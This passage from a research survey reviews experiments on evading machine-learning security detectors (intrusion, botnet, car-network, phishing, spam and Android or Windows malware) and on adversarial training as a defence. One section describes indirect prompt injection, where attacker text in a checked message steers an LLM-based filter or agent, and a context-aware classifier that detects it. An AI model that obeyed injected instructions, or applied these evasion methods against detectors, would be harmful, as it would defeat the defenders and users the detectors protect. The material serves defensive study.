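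Much of this fragility comes from the datasets. The first attack kept changing the service to IRC, an old chat system, and raising a count of accesses to certain files, because NSL-KDD records with these properties are nearly all benign. The detector was also weak to begin with. One model labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 unaltered malicious test records (39%) as benign, and the success rate covers only the remaining 3,884.

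The altered records may also no longer describe the original attack. An attacker breaking into a web server can't move the break-in to a chat service, and a flow that switches from UDP to TCP is a different exchange. The protocol rules exclude impossible records, but they still allow records of traffic that would be useless to the attacker.

Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check whether the altered flows would still do harm, since that would require a network like the one that produced the old data. They tried to address this by locking some features, arguing that an attacker who must leave an attack's essential features unchanged may still succeed by changing the others. They took 317 malicious records that the model had classified correctly with high confidence and attacked each under 55,723 different selections of locked features, for a total of more than 17 million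 attempts. The success rate began to fall when the attacker could change only about 12 of the 41 features. When the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, it was slightly below 50%.

This shows that evading the model does not depend on one or two particular features. But a real attacker does not control a random selection of features. The sender of a flow controls its size and timing together, but not the replies. The relevant success rate is therefore the one for that group of features, and it may be well above or below the average over random groups.

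### When the attack has to obey learned rules

A year later, most of the same researchers reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* reports that up to 82% of the adversarial examples made by projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images, violated the data's constraints, and that constrained data are naturally more robust than images.

The researchers learned the rules with an algorithm that starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that a real record breaks. Suppose the records show SSH, a remote-login service, only over TCP, the time service NTP only over UDP, and the name service DNS over both. The algorithm then keeps the rule "SSH needs TCP" and deletes "DNS needs UDP". If the data contained no DNS over TCP, it would keep the second rule too, although the protocol allows the combination. Some learned rules therefore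 hold in the dataset but not in networks generally.

To keep the number of possible rules manageable, the researchers reduced NSL-KDD to 11 features, which lowered the detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The algorithm found 5,330 rules, including one that a rejected connection carries no bytes. That rule is correct for this dataset because its byte count starts only after the connection opens.

The researchers then repaired examples that broke a rule, changing no more than 20% of the features, and counted unrepairable examples as correctly classified. This raised the model's accuracy under attack, by as much as 34% on a second dataset, which consisted of phishing pages. On the network data, accuracy also rose when the attack ran for many steps, because more of its examples could not be repaired.

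Counting a broken rule as a detection assumes that the defender checks records against the rules and discards any that break them. But rules learned from the training records alone also rejected 1.7% of the unaltered test records. At that rate, a defender would reject about 17,000 flows a day on a network that carries a million.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, mainly because they used different attacks. Projected gradient descent shifts nearly every feature a little, so it has many chances to break a rule. The attack from 2020 changed about four inputs. The later study also included a saliency-based attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for projected gradient descent, and the researchers could repair almost all of them. Rules protect considerably against an image attack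 applied without adaptation, but much less against one that changes few features.

The 2020 rules covered only which features can occur with which protocol, while the later rules covered combinations of all the features and kept each feature within the range seen for its type of attack. It is unknown how many of the successful examples from 2020 would satisfy the stricter rules.

### Adding traffic to hide a botnet

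In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) built the rules into the attack. At each step, their algorithm finds the feature with the largest gradient. If other features depend on it, the algorithm changes one representative of the group, such as the number of packets sent, and recomputes the rest. If the result is too far from the original record, it halves the change and tries again. The attacker may only add traffic, so the malware's own communication stays unchanged.

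The experiments used recordings of Neris, a botnet whose traffic researchers had captured at a Czech university. The first detector classified single connections, with a mediocre F1 score of 0.70. The gradient-based attack evaded it every time with small changes. But an attack that chose the features and the size of the changes at random succeeded in 73% of cases, so an attacker hardly needed the gradient.

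The second detector performed much better, with an F1 score of 0.97. It used 756 statistics computed for each port over one-minute windows, and the attacker could influence 432 of them. The attack reached a success rate of 99%, while random changes did poorly. With a large enough budget, the attack never needed more than 12 added connections. In one example, each added connection sent 87 packets of 1,292 bytes to a server the attacker controlled, for a total of about 1.3 megabytes across all the connections.

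Twelve connections take little effort to make, but these may not be realistic. Each lasts more than seven minutes and receives no packets, because Chernikova and Oprea assumed for simplicity that the server never answers. An ordinary TCP connection can't work like this, since the receiver has to acknowledge what arrives. The original logs do contain a record like this, with 110 packets sent and none received, so the monitor can produce one. If the server answered normally, the features for received traffic would also change, and the attack did not account for those changes.

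The researchers also attacked a detector of malicious internet domains, trained on the web logs of a company with more than 100,000 machines. A well-known image attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner fooled it 98% of the time, but the records it produced were impossible. In one record, a single machine had made 233.56 connections to a domain, but the average per machine was 59.94, when the two numbers should be equal. When the researchers repaired the records by recomputing the dependent features, only 2 of 412 malicious domains still evaded the detector. Their own attack, which kept the features consistent throughout, succeeded 98.3% of the time.

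In the phishing experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues, by contrast, repairing the samples after an image attack made the attack far more successful. Their solver looked for the smallest correction, whereas Chernikova and Oprea kept one feature of each group and overwrote the others, which probably undid most of the attack's effect.

An attacker may be unable to produce a record even if it is consistent. In one successful example, the domain's registration age rose from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea note that their method can hold this feature fixed if changing it is impractical, but the 98.3% includes attacks that could change it.

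An attacker without access to the model did worse. When the training data contained equal numbers of malicious and benign domains, 40% of the adversarial examples transferred to logistic regression and 51.7% to a random forest, a collection of decision trees. With 50 benign domains for each malicious one, the rates rose to 98.2% and 94.8%. Real networks carry far more benign than malicious traffic, so the second pair of rates may be closer to those in practice. However, the neural network trained on the unbalanced data was also less accurate, and less accurate detectors are easier to evade.

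### Forged messages in a car

The control units in a car exchange messages over a shared line called the controller area network, or CAN bus. A message consists mainly of an identifier and up to 64 bits of data, such as the engine speed. Nothing in it proves who sent it, so an attacker who controls one unit can silence another and send forged messages in its place. Some detectors learn to predict or reconstruct normal messages and raise an alarm if the actual messages differ too much from their output.

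Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, adapted three image attacks to six automotive intrusion detectors. Most of these detectors examine 40 consecutive messages at a time, some forged and some real. The attacker can alter only the forged messages, which must fit with the real ones around them. After each step, the attack therefore discarded any change to a real message and rounded the forged values to numbers that the message format can express.

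The table gives the average percentage-point change in recall, the share of forged messages that the detectors catch. The first attack takes progressively smaller steps along the sign of the gradient. The second follows the gradient itself. The third, DeepFool, treats the detector as linear, estimates where its decision boundary lies and steps just past it.

| What the attacker has | Gradient sign | Gradient | DeepFool |
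|---|---|---|---|
| The detector itself | −7.8 | −20.1 | −30.9 |
| Its training data, but not the model | −0.8 | −5.7 | −10.4 |
| Separate recordings of similar traffic | −2.0 | −5.2 | −10.4 |

These effects are far smaller than the near-total evasion in the experiments on flow records. Access to the model made the best attack three times as effective, while having the exact training data was no better than having similar data. Results also varied widely around the averages. Some DeepFool examples were prepared on the simplest substitute, without access to the target or its data. In tests on real recorded attacks, they cut recall by about 85 points against five of the six detectors for one type of forged signal but had no effect for another type.

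Some alterations seemed to make forged messages easier to catch, by as much as 17 points. Longari and colleagues suggest that an alteration prepared on the wrong model can make an attack more conspicuous. This may not fully explain the result, because the average alteration in the most extreme case rounded to zero, and changes that small seem unlikely to have had so large an effect.

More seriously for the attacker, a message altered to evade detection may no longer do any harm. In attacks that gradually push a signal towards a false value, the algorithms often altered the signal so much that it looked like normal traffic again, so the forged messages evaded the detector but lost their intended effect. The drop in recall includes these cases as successes, so it overstates what the attacker gains. Some attacks hardly needed alteration to evade detection. When the attacker replaced current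 messages with genuine ones recorded earlier, the best detector caught only 36% of the replayed messages, even unaltered.

The attacker also has to send forged messages on time, because messages on the bus follow a regular rhythm and a late one would expose the forgery. A control unit's small processor may be too slow to compute a gradient attack between two messages. Longari and colleagues therefore considered an attacker who computes a whole evasive sequence in advance and waits until the traffic on the bus suits it. This attacker does not need fast computation but can attack only at certain moments.

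### Access, feedback and retraining

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, revised in March 2026, argues that most attacks in the literature assume access that an outsider would not have. Most research on intrusion detectors alters the feature vector, which exists only inside the detector, where an outsider cannot edit it. An outsider also cannot easily obtain the model, because some organisations build their own and those that buy one configure it in different ways.

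Even black-box attacks are difficult against an intrusion detector, because it sends its alerts to the defender's security staff, whereas an online image classifier returns its answer to whoever submits a picture. An attacker who could read those alerts would already have deep access to the network and could find an evasion by trial and error, without computing gradients. A transfer attack still requires some idea of which features the detector uses. An attacker can guess them from popular public datasets, but defenders can choose features that are hard to influence from outside.

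This argument is strong against query attacks that need thousands of answers, but weaker against those that need only a few. If a detector blocks traffic automatically, the attacker can learn something from a broken connection, and the paper lists such indirect signals as one of three routes that might be feasible. The other two are to change packets blindly, without any model, and to train a substitute on data similar to the target's. The experiments offer some support for both. Random changes usually evaded the weaker botnet detector, and substitutes trained on separate data worked very well on NSL-KDD and moderately well in cars. But in all these tests the attacker knew which features the detector used, and the paper doubts that attackers would know this.

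The paper also tests the effect of retraining. Most studies attack a model that never changes, but real networks change, so defenders have to update their detectors to cope with concept drift. The researchers periodically retrained a detector on recent data and found that this made gradient-based attacks less effective, even though the new data included no adversarial examples created for training. This is probably because retraining moves the decision boundary, so an example prepared against an earlier model may no longer evade the updated one.

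How well retraining protects a detector depends on how far it moves the decision boundary. To an attacker with an outdated copy, the retrained detector is another model trained on different data. Sheatsley and colleagues tested a similar situation by transferring adversarial examples between networks that shared no training records, and on average most of the examples still worked. They suspected that the first attack transferred less well because it stopped as soon as an example crossed the boundary. An attacker who pushes examples further could probably still evade the detector after small updates, but would have to alter more traffic. However, the networks were trained on fifths of a single dataset, and a detector retrained after the traffic has really changed may differ much more from its predecessor.

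## Experiments on phishing, spam and text classifiers

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or e-mail provider so that visitors type in their passwords. Phishers write it in HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. HTML is discrete, like a program, but phishers have far more freedom than malware authors because many different HTML files produce the same picture on the screen. Spammers have similar freedom, since they can word the same offer in many ways. An altered page is also easy to check, because anyone who opens it can see whether it still looks right, whereas testing an altered program means running it in a sandbox.

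A phishing page or message has to convince a person, and how much this restricts the attacker depends on what the detector examines. Many phishing detectors read the page's HTML and address, while the visitor looks at the displayed page, so an attacker can alter the code without the visitor noticing. Other detectors examine a screenshot or the logo in it. To evade them, an attacker has to change something the visitor also sees, which is much the same problem as altering a photograph.

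### Changes to the page and changes to the vector

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) compares changes to real phishing pages with changes to feature vectors. An extended version, *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2022), adds further attacks. The researchers trained 18 detectors, one for each combination of three types of model, two collections of pages (DeltaPhish and Zenodo) and three sets of features: 35 features of the address, 22 of the HTML, or all 57. Most features range from −1, typical of benign pages, to 1, typical of phishing pages.

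The simplest attack takes about a dozen lines of code and a rough idea of which features such detectors use. The attacker replaces the address with a shortened one and, on the DeltaPhish pages, adds 50 invisible links to the page's own site. The attacker sends no queries and never learns whether the changes helped. On DeltaPhish, the attack lowered the detection rate from 86% to 36% for logistic regression, and from nearly 95% to about 80% for a random forest and a convolutional network. On Zenodo, where the attack disguised the existing links instead of adding new ones, the random forest's detection rate showed no statistically significant drop.

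Blind changes can also make phishing pages easier to detect. A random forest that used only web addresses caught 56% of the original DeltaPhish pages but about 84% after the attack, probably because its features include the use of a known link-shortening service as a sign of phishing.

Changing the feature vector directly was far more effective than changing the actual pages. When the researchers set most of the HTML features to −1, all three DeltaPhish detectors that relied on HTML missed the altered samples. When changes to the vector respected the dependencies between features, the results were sometimes close to those from changing the pages. Yuan and colleagues argue that even the unrestricted changes are realistic for an attacker who can write to the detector's memory, for instance on a compromised computer, but an attacker who controls the victim's computer has easier ways to get a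 password than a phishing page.

The extended study tried 24 more changes to the HTML, 11 of them invisible to visitors. Adding a large hidden page was the most effective and reduced the random forest's detection rate on DeltaPhish from 94.5% to 3.7%. The most effective plainly visible change, to the colour of the text, had little effect on most detectors. These results are for the best change in each group, chosen after the tests, so a phisher who picked one without testing it would do worse on average. On eight detectors from an evasion competition, the hidden page lowered the average phishing probability from about 0.90 to 0.02 for two but slightly raised it for four others.

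One defence is to leave out the features an attacker is likely to change. A detector that uses only addresses is unaffected by changes in the HTML, but its accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. Without any attack, the address-only random forest caught 98% of phishing pages on Zenodo and 45% on DeltaPhish. With all the features, the random forest caught 98% and 97%. A defender could also check whether the added links lead anywhere, but this would mean following every link on every page.

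### Searching with thirty queries

In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker the detector's confidence score. They assembled 16 changes, 14 of them new, that together target all 22 HTML features while preserving the page's function and appearance. The search chooses changes separately for each page because different pages are vulnerable to different changes, as *PhishLang* (2024), which presents a phishing detector built on a small language model, points out. The search tries 11 of the changes once each and keeps those that lower the score, then adds hidden elements over five rounds, for a total of 36 queries.

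One of the features measures the share of a page's links and images that point to other websites. Its value is 1 if the share is above 0.30, −1 if it is below 0.15, and 0 in between. If 24 of a page's 50 elements are external, the share is 0.48. Adding 50 hidden internal links lowers the share to 0.24 and the value to 0, which is still suspicious. Getting the share below 0.15 takes 111 links. An attacker can calculate this number from the thresholds, which a blind attacker does not know. The feature's gradient would not help, because it is zero almost everywhere.

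The table gives the percentage of 100 phishing pages from DeltaPhish that each detector caught when set to raise false alarms on 1% of benign pages. The informed attack adds just enough links to cross a threshold.

| Detector | Features | No attack | 50 hidden links | Informed attack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | HTML | 81 | 33 | 78 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | HTML and address | 94 | 93 | 90 | 0 |
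| Random forest | HTML | 95 | 90 | 79 | 0 |
| Random forest | HTML and address | 97 | 96 | 90 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | HTML | 72 | 51 | 53 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | HTML and address | 86 | 77 | 72 | 0 |

About 30 queries were enough for every page to evade every detector. Using features of the address did not prevent evasion, even though the attack never changed the address.

Montaruli and colleagues describe this as a black-box attack, but they designed the changes around the features that the detectors used. A phisher could find these features in the research literature, but a vendor may use others. Several changes also work only if the detector reads the HTML without running the page's scripts. A script restores the original content when a browser opens the page, so a detector that waited for the scripts to finish would read that content too. Yuan and colleagues left this step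 out of their feature extractor because users won't wait several seconds for each page. The hidden elements would remain whether or not the scripts ran. Montaruli and colleagues did not test any defences.

### Altered logos

A logo-based detector identifies the brand from the logo in a screenshot and reports phishing if the page's address doesn't belong to that brand. To avoid false alarms, it ignores any logo it can't identify with high confidence. An attacker therefore only has to lower that confidence, not make one brand's logo pass for another's. If the detector needs a probability of 0.8 and an altered logo gets only 0.5, the page passes as benign, even though the correct brand still scores highest.

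Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, used an image method almost unchanged. They trained a neural network to produce small pixel changes that push the probability of every brand down to 0.5 or less. Training took between 8 minutes and about 12 hours, depending on which logo recogniser they targeted. The trained network then took 0.7 seconds to alter each logo.

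The researchers tested four logo recognisers that covered 181 brands and were set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of logos from other brands. An attacker who trained against the same recogniser the defender used evaded it more than 95% of the time. In transfer attacks, where the attacker trained against a different recogniser, the most effective network evaded detection at least 42% of the time, whichever recogniser the defender used. However, all the recognisers were trained on the same collection of logos, which probably helped the alterations transfer.

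Lee and colleagues also tested adversarial training on one recogniser. When they replaced 30% to 70% of its training logos with altered ones, the original attack's success rate fell from over 80% to below 20%. They then trained a new attack network against each retrained recogniser, and the success rate rose to 90%, 80% and 60%, with the lowest rate for the recogniser trained on the most altered logos. The defence therefore offers only limited protection against an attacker who adapts to it.

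A phisher doesn't have to keep changes to a logo small. *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me* builds on the observation that people overlook even large changes if the logo still conveys the same brand. For text logos, a different font can be enough. For pictures, the researchers used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create variants in the same style. The resulting pages got past advanced visual detectors, and user studies with 150 people confirmed that they were still effective.

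Attackers can also simply remove the logo, which leaves a logo-based detector with nothing to identify. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that simple and adversarial changes both seriously weakened logo-based detectors, and that the adversarial changes transferred between models. Methods that compare whole screenshots were more stable.

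### Whether people still fall for the page

Lee and colleagues showed pairs of logos to 30 students, who had five seconds to rate each pair's similarity from 1 to 5. When the pair was an original and its altered version, 66% of the ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 95% for identical pairs. This suggests that the changes are hard to spot, but it doesn't show whether anyone would type a password into a phishing page with an altered logo.

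In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people to judge screenshots of whole pages. Half saw legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages, while the other half saw legitimate pages and phishing pages that had evaded a detector. The researchers made some of the evasive pages themselves, by altering pages until a random forest that normally caught 98% of phishing missed them. The rest came from real attacks.

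Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages. Adding small images at the bottom, making the password visible or changing the background had no significant effect, with recognition rates between 50% and 56%. Participants recognised 85% of the pages with added typing errors and 63% of the pages from real attacks. Text was the reason they gave most often for suspecting a page. When the background had changed, only 4% of the analysed answers mentioned it.

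These results are a problem for any perturbation budget based on the number of pixels changed, because a misspelled word makes people much more suspicious than a new background does, even though the misspelling changes far less of the picture.

Even so, adding typing errors may help the attacker. The random forest lets about 2% of ordinary phishing pages through, and 49% of people fail to recognise such a page, so about 1% of attempts get past both. A page with typing errors that evades the detector still deceives 15% of people. Adding errors would therefore deceive more people overall if at least one altered page in 15 got through. This calculation is rough, because the participants knew they were looking for phishing and had no reason to type anything in. People who aren't expecting phishing would probably miss more of it.

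### Language models as spam filters

In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer tested DistilBERT, a small language model, as a spam filter for text messages. Trained on a public collection of messages, it classified 98.75% of test messages correctly. The researchers then altered a few spam messages with character substitutions, extra spaces and a harmless closing phrase. The model still classified all of them as spam, and the spam probability changed only modestly in most of the examples shown.

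The same study reduced the accuracy of an image classifier from 98.63% to 0.41%, but this doesn't show that text is harder to attack, because the changes to the images were chosen using the model's gradient, while the changes to the messages were fixed in advance. Ebrahimi and colleagues found with their news classifier that character changes chosen by gradient can be very effective. The spam experiment suggests that the misspellings spammers used in 2004 may no longer be enough, although a handful of messages is weak evidence. The filter also missed 5 of the 71 unaltered spam messages in the test set (about 7%).

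Paraphrasing gives an attacker more ways to change a message than misspelling does. A language model can rewrite the whole message and keep its purpose, and the attacker can submit new versions until one gets past the classifier. This doesn't require the classifier's gradients, and the rewritten text has none of the spelling errors that make readers suspicious.

### Text that the detector may obey

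A classifier like DistilBERT outputs the probability that a message is phishing, and the words in the message can only raise or lower that probability. A defender may instead ask a general-purpose language model whether the message is phishing. The model then receives the defender's question and the attacker's text as one sequence of words, with no firm boundary between them. If the attacker's text includes an instruction to the model, the model may follow it, an attack that researchers call indirect prompt injection.

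An attacker who has the model could optimise such a sentence with greedy coordinate gradient, but one who doesn't can write it in ordinary language and try different wordings. The main constraint is again that a human reader might notice text meant for a machine. An attacker can hide the text in a web page, where the browser doesn't have to display it, but not in a plain text message. The HTML experiments are therefore relevant here too. A detector that reads only what appears on the screen would also miss hidden instructions, which in this case protects it.

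*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) is mostly about agents, language models that use tools such as e-mail or a bank account on someone's behalf. A common defence is a separate classifier that removes malicious sentences before the agent reads the text. According to Liu and colleagues, existing classifiers tend to fail when attackers reword their instructions to evade detection, partly because most of them ignore what the user asked for. For example, a sentence about transferring money is normal if the user wants to pay a bill, but not if the user asked for a restaurant review.

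Their own classifier takes this into account. An encoder $\phi$ turns any text into a list of numbers. For each sentence $s_j$ in a document $s$ that the agent reads for a request $q$, the classifier receives two such lists:

$$\phi(s_j) \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j})$$

Here $s_{-j}$ is the document without the sentence. The first list represents the sentence alone, and the second shows how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and document together.

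Liu and colleagues hardened the classifier in two ways. One used projected gradient descent, the standard image attack, to alter the lists of numbers that represent the text. The altered lists may not correspond to any real sentence. The other used paraphrases written by a language model, which are real text but weren't optimised against the classifier. Both methods made the classifier more robust, the paraphrases somewhat more so. In tests with fixed and adaptive attacks, the classifier stopped more attacks than earlier defences, left the agent better able to do its work, or both. Training on more adversarial text improved security but made the agent less useful, because the classifier removed more harmless sentences.

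These results don't translate directly into evasion rates for a phishing filter. An injected instruction has to make an agent carry out a particular action, perhaps over several steps, whereas a phisher needs to change only one verdict, which may be easier. But a defender can be stricter with a filter, because it has no reason to follow instructions in the messages it checks, while an agent often has to act on what it reads. Liu and colleagues note that the most advanced models are getting better at recognising injected instructions, but that their cost will push many developers towards weaker ones. Cost is a particular concern for e-mail, where a filter has to check every message.

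### Higher success or less effort?

Attacks on phishing, spam and text classifiers faced looser constraints than attacks on malware and network traffic detectors, but they were not clearly more successful. The search by Montaruli and colleagues evaded every detector with every phishing page, but the attacks by Pierazzi and colleagues on Android malware detectors and by Chernikova and Oprea on botnet detectors were about as successful.

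The difference in effort is larger. The phishing search needed about 30 queries per page, while the malware attacks in *EXE-Bench* could use up to 500 per file. Even blind changes to a page sometimes worked well, unlike the random bytes that Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended to malware. Some of this advantage may come from the phishing detectors, which relied on a few dozen published features, many with fixed thresholds. A detector with less predictable features would probably take more queries to evade.

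The success of an attack on a text classifier depends on whether a program or a person changes the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues had little success replacing whole words because their rules for replacements were strict. An automatic search needs such rules because it can't otherwise check whether the meaning is preserved, but a spammer can ignore them and rewrite the whole message.

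## Experiments on training detectors with adversarial samples

Adversarial training lets defenders make use of attacks. With $n$ training examples $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$, it means solving

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \, \max_{\delta_i \in S} \, L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches the set $S$ of allowed changes for the one that raises the loss most on each example. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered examples. As $\theta$ changes, old adversarial examples may no longer be the worst case, so the standard method generates new ones throughout training.

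*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences on two malware datasets and found that all except adversarial training worked less well than on images. However, Hu and Tan (2017) showed how quickly an attacker can catch up. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, they trained a neural network to produce malware feature vectors that a detector would miss. After retraining on such vectors, the detector caught all of them, but it caught hardly any of the new ones produced once the generator was retrained against it. Grosse and colleagues found that some retraining made their networks harder to evade, but that using more adversarial samples raised the misclassification rate again, to as much as 79%.

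### What a valid example costs

If $S$ includes changes that break a program, the detector learns to resist attacks that nobody can carry out. This wastes effort and can also do harm. In the example of the five-feature detector described earlier, a malicious app has features 1 and 2, and an attack that treats features like pixels removes feature 1 and adds feature 4, leaving features 2 and 4. If feature 1 is a trace of the code that steals the victim's data, no working version of this malware has the new vector. But a harmless app with only features 2 and 4 does have it. Training the detector to label that vector as malware would stop no version of this malware and would cause a false alarm on every such harmless app.

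Valid adversarial examples take far more computation to generate than altered feature vectors. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured how long several attacks need per example. Projected gradient descent altered a malware feature vector in 0.002 seconds, while AIMED, a genetic attack that alters actual Windows programs and runs them in a sandbox, took 45.3 seconds. At these speeds, 1,500 examples take 3 seconds with the gradient attack and almost 19 hours with AIMED. Generating a fresh set for each of ten passes over the training data would take about eight days with AIMED.

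To save computation, researchers often attack a trained model once, add the resulting adversarial examples to its training data and retrain it. They can also train normally at first and use adversarial examples only in later passes over the data. Both methods still require an attack that alters programs without breaking them, and for many kinds of data nobody has built one.

### Cheap examples against realistic attacks

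Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a model on unrealistic adversarial examples, which take little compute to generate, protects it against realistic attacks. They did this for text, botnet traffic and Windows malware.

The text experiments used DistilBERT to classify film reviews, offensive tweets and news stories. The low-compute attack replaced characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker neutralised 87.4% of the successful character attacks but only 7.3% of the synonym attacks.

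For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was Chernikova and Oprea's, which keeps dependent features consistent. The low-compute attack was projected gradient descent, and none of its examples satisfied the constraints of network data. For Windows malware, the researchers hardened a random forest with 1,500 examples from either AIMED or projected gradient descent. A random forest has no useful gradient, so they ran projected gradient descent on a substitute neural network.

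The table gives the percentage of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

| Data | No hardening | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News stories | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
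| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on adversarial examples that take little compute to generate gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Using more of these examples did not help. Four times as much training on character swaps never matched training on the synonym attack, and increasing the number of malware examples to 6,000 made no difference.

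The researchers also tried a genetic search that altered malware vectors while obeying written rules. For example, the number of individual imports could not exceed the stated total. All its examples satisfied the rules, but training on them left the detector slightly worse than before, at 75.8%, so satisfying the rules does not guarantee that an example is useful for training.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the direction and distance that the attacks move an example. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between changes made by low-compute attacks and those made by realistic attacks was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. For distance, they divided how far an attack moved each example by the distance to the nearest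 correctly classified example of the target class. For malware, this ratio averaged 42 for AIMED and about 0.02 for the low-compute attacks. AIMED changed many features that record imported functions, whereas the genetic search on vectors changed mainly byte frequencies.

In the botnet data, both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A detector that learned to discount a high value there would resist both. The perfect scores might therefore not hold against another realistic attack that uses different features.

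The direction and size of the changes can't fully explain how much unrealistic examples help. The realistic and unrealistic attacks were about as similar in text as in botnet detection, yet training on the unrealistic examples helped much less in text. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that synonym replacements reached a wider range of the model's internal representations than character swaps did. The malware experiment also doesn't isolate realism as the cause, because the unrealistic examples differed from the realistic ones in size as well as validity, and the researchers didn't test unrealistic examples with changes as large as AIMED's. Nor did they test the hardened malware detector on a different realistic attack, so its 95.2% only measures protection against the attack used in training. In text, training on one synonym attack did protect against another about as well.

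### Learning which features occur together

A defender can train a detector on feature vectors that working malware could have, without building the malware. This is easier than the task of an attacker, who must produce a working program. Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, learn from data which Android feature vectors are plausible.

Their method looks for two kinds of dependency between features. If two features always occur together, a vector with one must have the other. The method sorts features that are only strongly correlated into groups, and an added feature must come with at least one other from its group. For example, code that sends text messages normally comes with the permission to send them, so if an attack adds only the code's feature to the vector, the method adds the permission. This correction corresponds to the side-effect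 features $\eta$ in the theory of Cortellazzi and colleagues, but it is based on correlations instead of real code.

Retraining on a wide variety of these feature vectors improved robustness by 77.9% against working adversarial apps made with transformations the detector had not seen. Training was up to 70 times faster than with working apps. The learned dependencies were also used to filter out apps that had some features but lacked others that usually occur with them. This filter caught 89.6% of adversarial examples on average. It suits attacks that add isolated features, but is less suited to attacks that copy complete pieces of code from benign apps, since the copied code includes many of the features that usually occur together.

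Two features may always occur together in the training apps only because nobody has yet written an app with one and not the other. A defender who excludes such apps from training leaves a gap for an attacker who writes one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection* (2024) uses domain constraints to build a new feature space in which ordinary malware and adversarial examples have more similar distributions. The aim is to stop the detector from relying on chance correlations in its training data.

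### Training against an attacker that learns

*REPLICANT* keeps the working code and searches for adversarial examples more efficiently. It uses a reinforcement-learning agent to insert pieces of code from benign Android apps into malware. The researchers recorded the features that each piece adds, so the agent can train on feature vectors while choosing only changes that real code can produce. The agent learns a general strategy for choosing pieces instead of starting a new search for every app.

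In a black-box attack where the agent received only the detector's verdicts, it evaded detection for 78.8% of malware within 20 queries, averaged over many combinations of substitute and target models. To harden the detector, the researchers also gave the agent the detector's score. They ran 15 rounds, each with a newly trained agent, and added every successful example to the detector's training data. As the detector improved, successful examples became rarer, so later agents trained for longer.

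The table shows results for seven detectors that use the DREBIN features. The F1 scores are for unaltered apps in the first month after training. The evasion rates count only malware that all the detectors recognised when unaltered. The unseen attack is Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which picks pieces of code by their effect on the detector's score.

| Detector | F1 before (%) | F1 after (%) | Evasion by the learned attack (%) | Evasion by the unseen attack (%) |
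|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Linear detector | 81.7 | 73.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| Sec-SVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| DeepDrebin, a plain neural network | 79.4 | 80.1 | 7.2 | 17.2 |
| RAMDA, a network with an autoencoder | 80.9 | 79.6 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| HCC, a network trained by comparing apps | 82.3 | 81.7 | 18.2 | 51.2 |
| DRMD, a network trained by reinforcement | 76.8 | 65.9 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
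| Average | 80.4 | 74.8 | 9.9 | 16.3 |

The trade-offs varied widely between detectors, which the average does not show. The random forest lost 1.5 points of F1 and became the hardest detector to evade, while Sec-SVM lost almost 18 points. HCC kept its accuracy, but the unseen attack still evaded it easily.

Training on the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues worked much less well. That attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and the learned attack 62.4%. According to *REPLICANT*, the older attack always takes the most effective pieces of code, so its examples resemble one another, whereas an agent that is still learning tries many combinations. Al-Dujaili and colleagues had seen a similar failure on Windows malware, where a model hardened against one form of rounding still missed 99% of the examples from another method.

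The unseen attack used the same pieces of code as the learned one, so it tested the detectors against a new way of choosing among known changes. In another experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors with half of the pieces. The learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half, but 91.3% when it could use all of them. The additional pieces were ordinary code from benign apps, which is plentiful. This rise in the success rate is the most serious result for adversarial training on malware, because a real attacker has no reason to use only the pieces the defender trained on.

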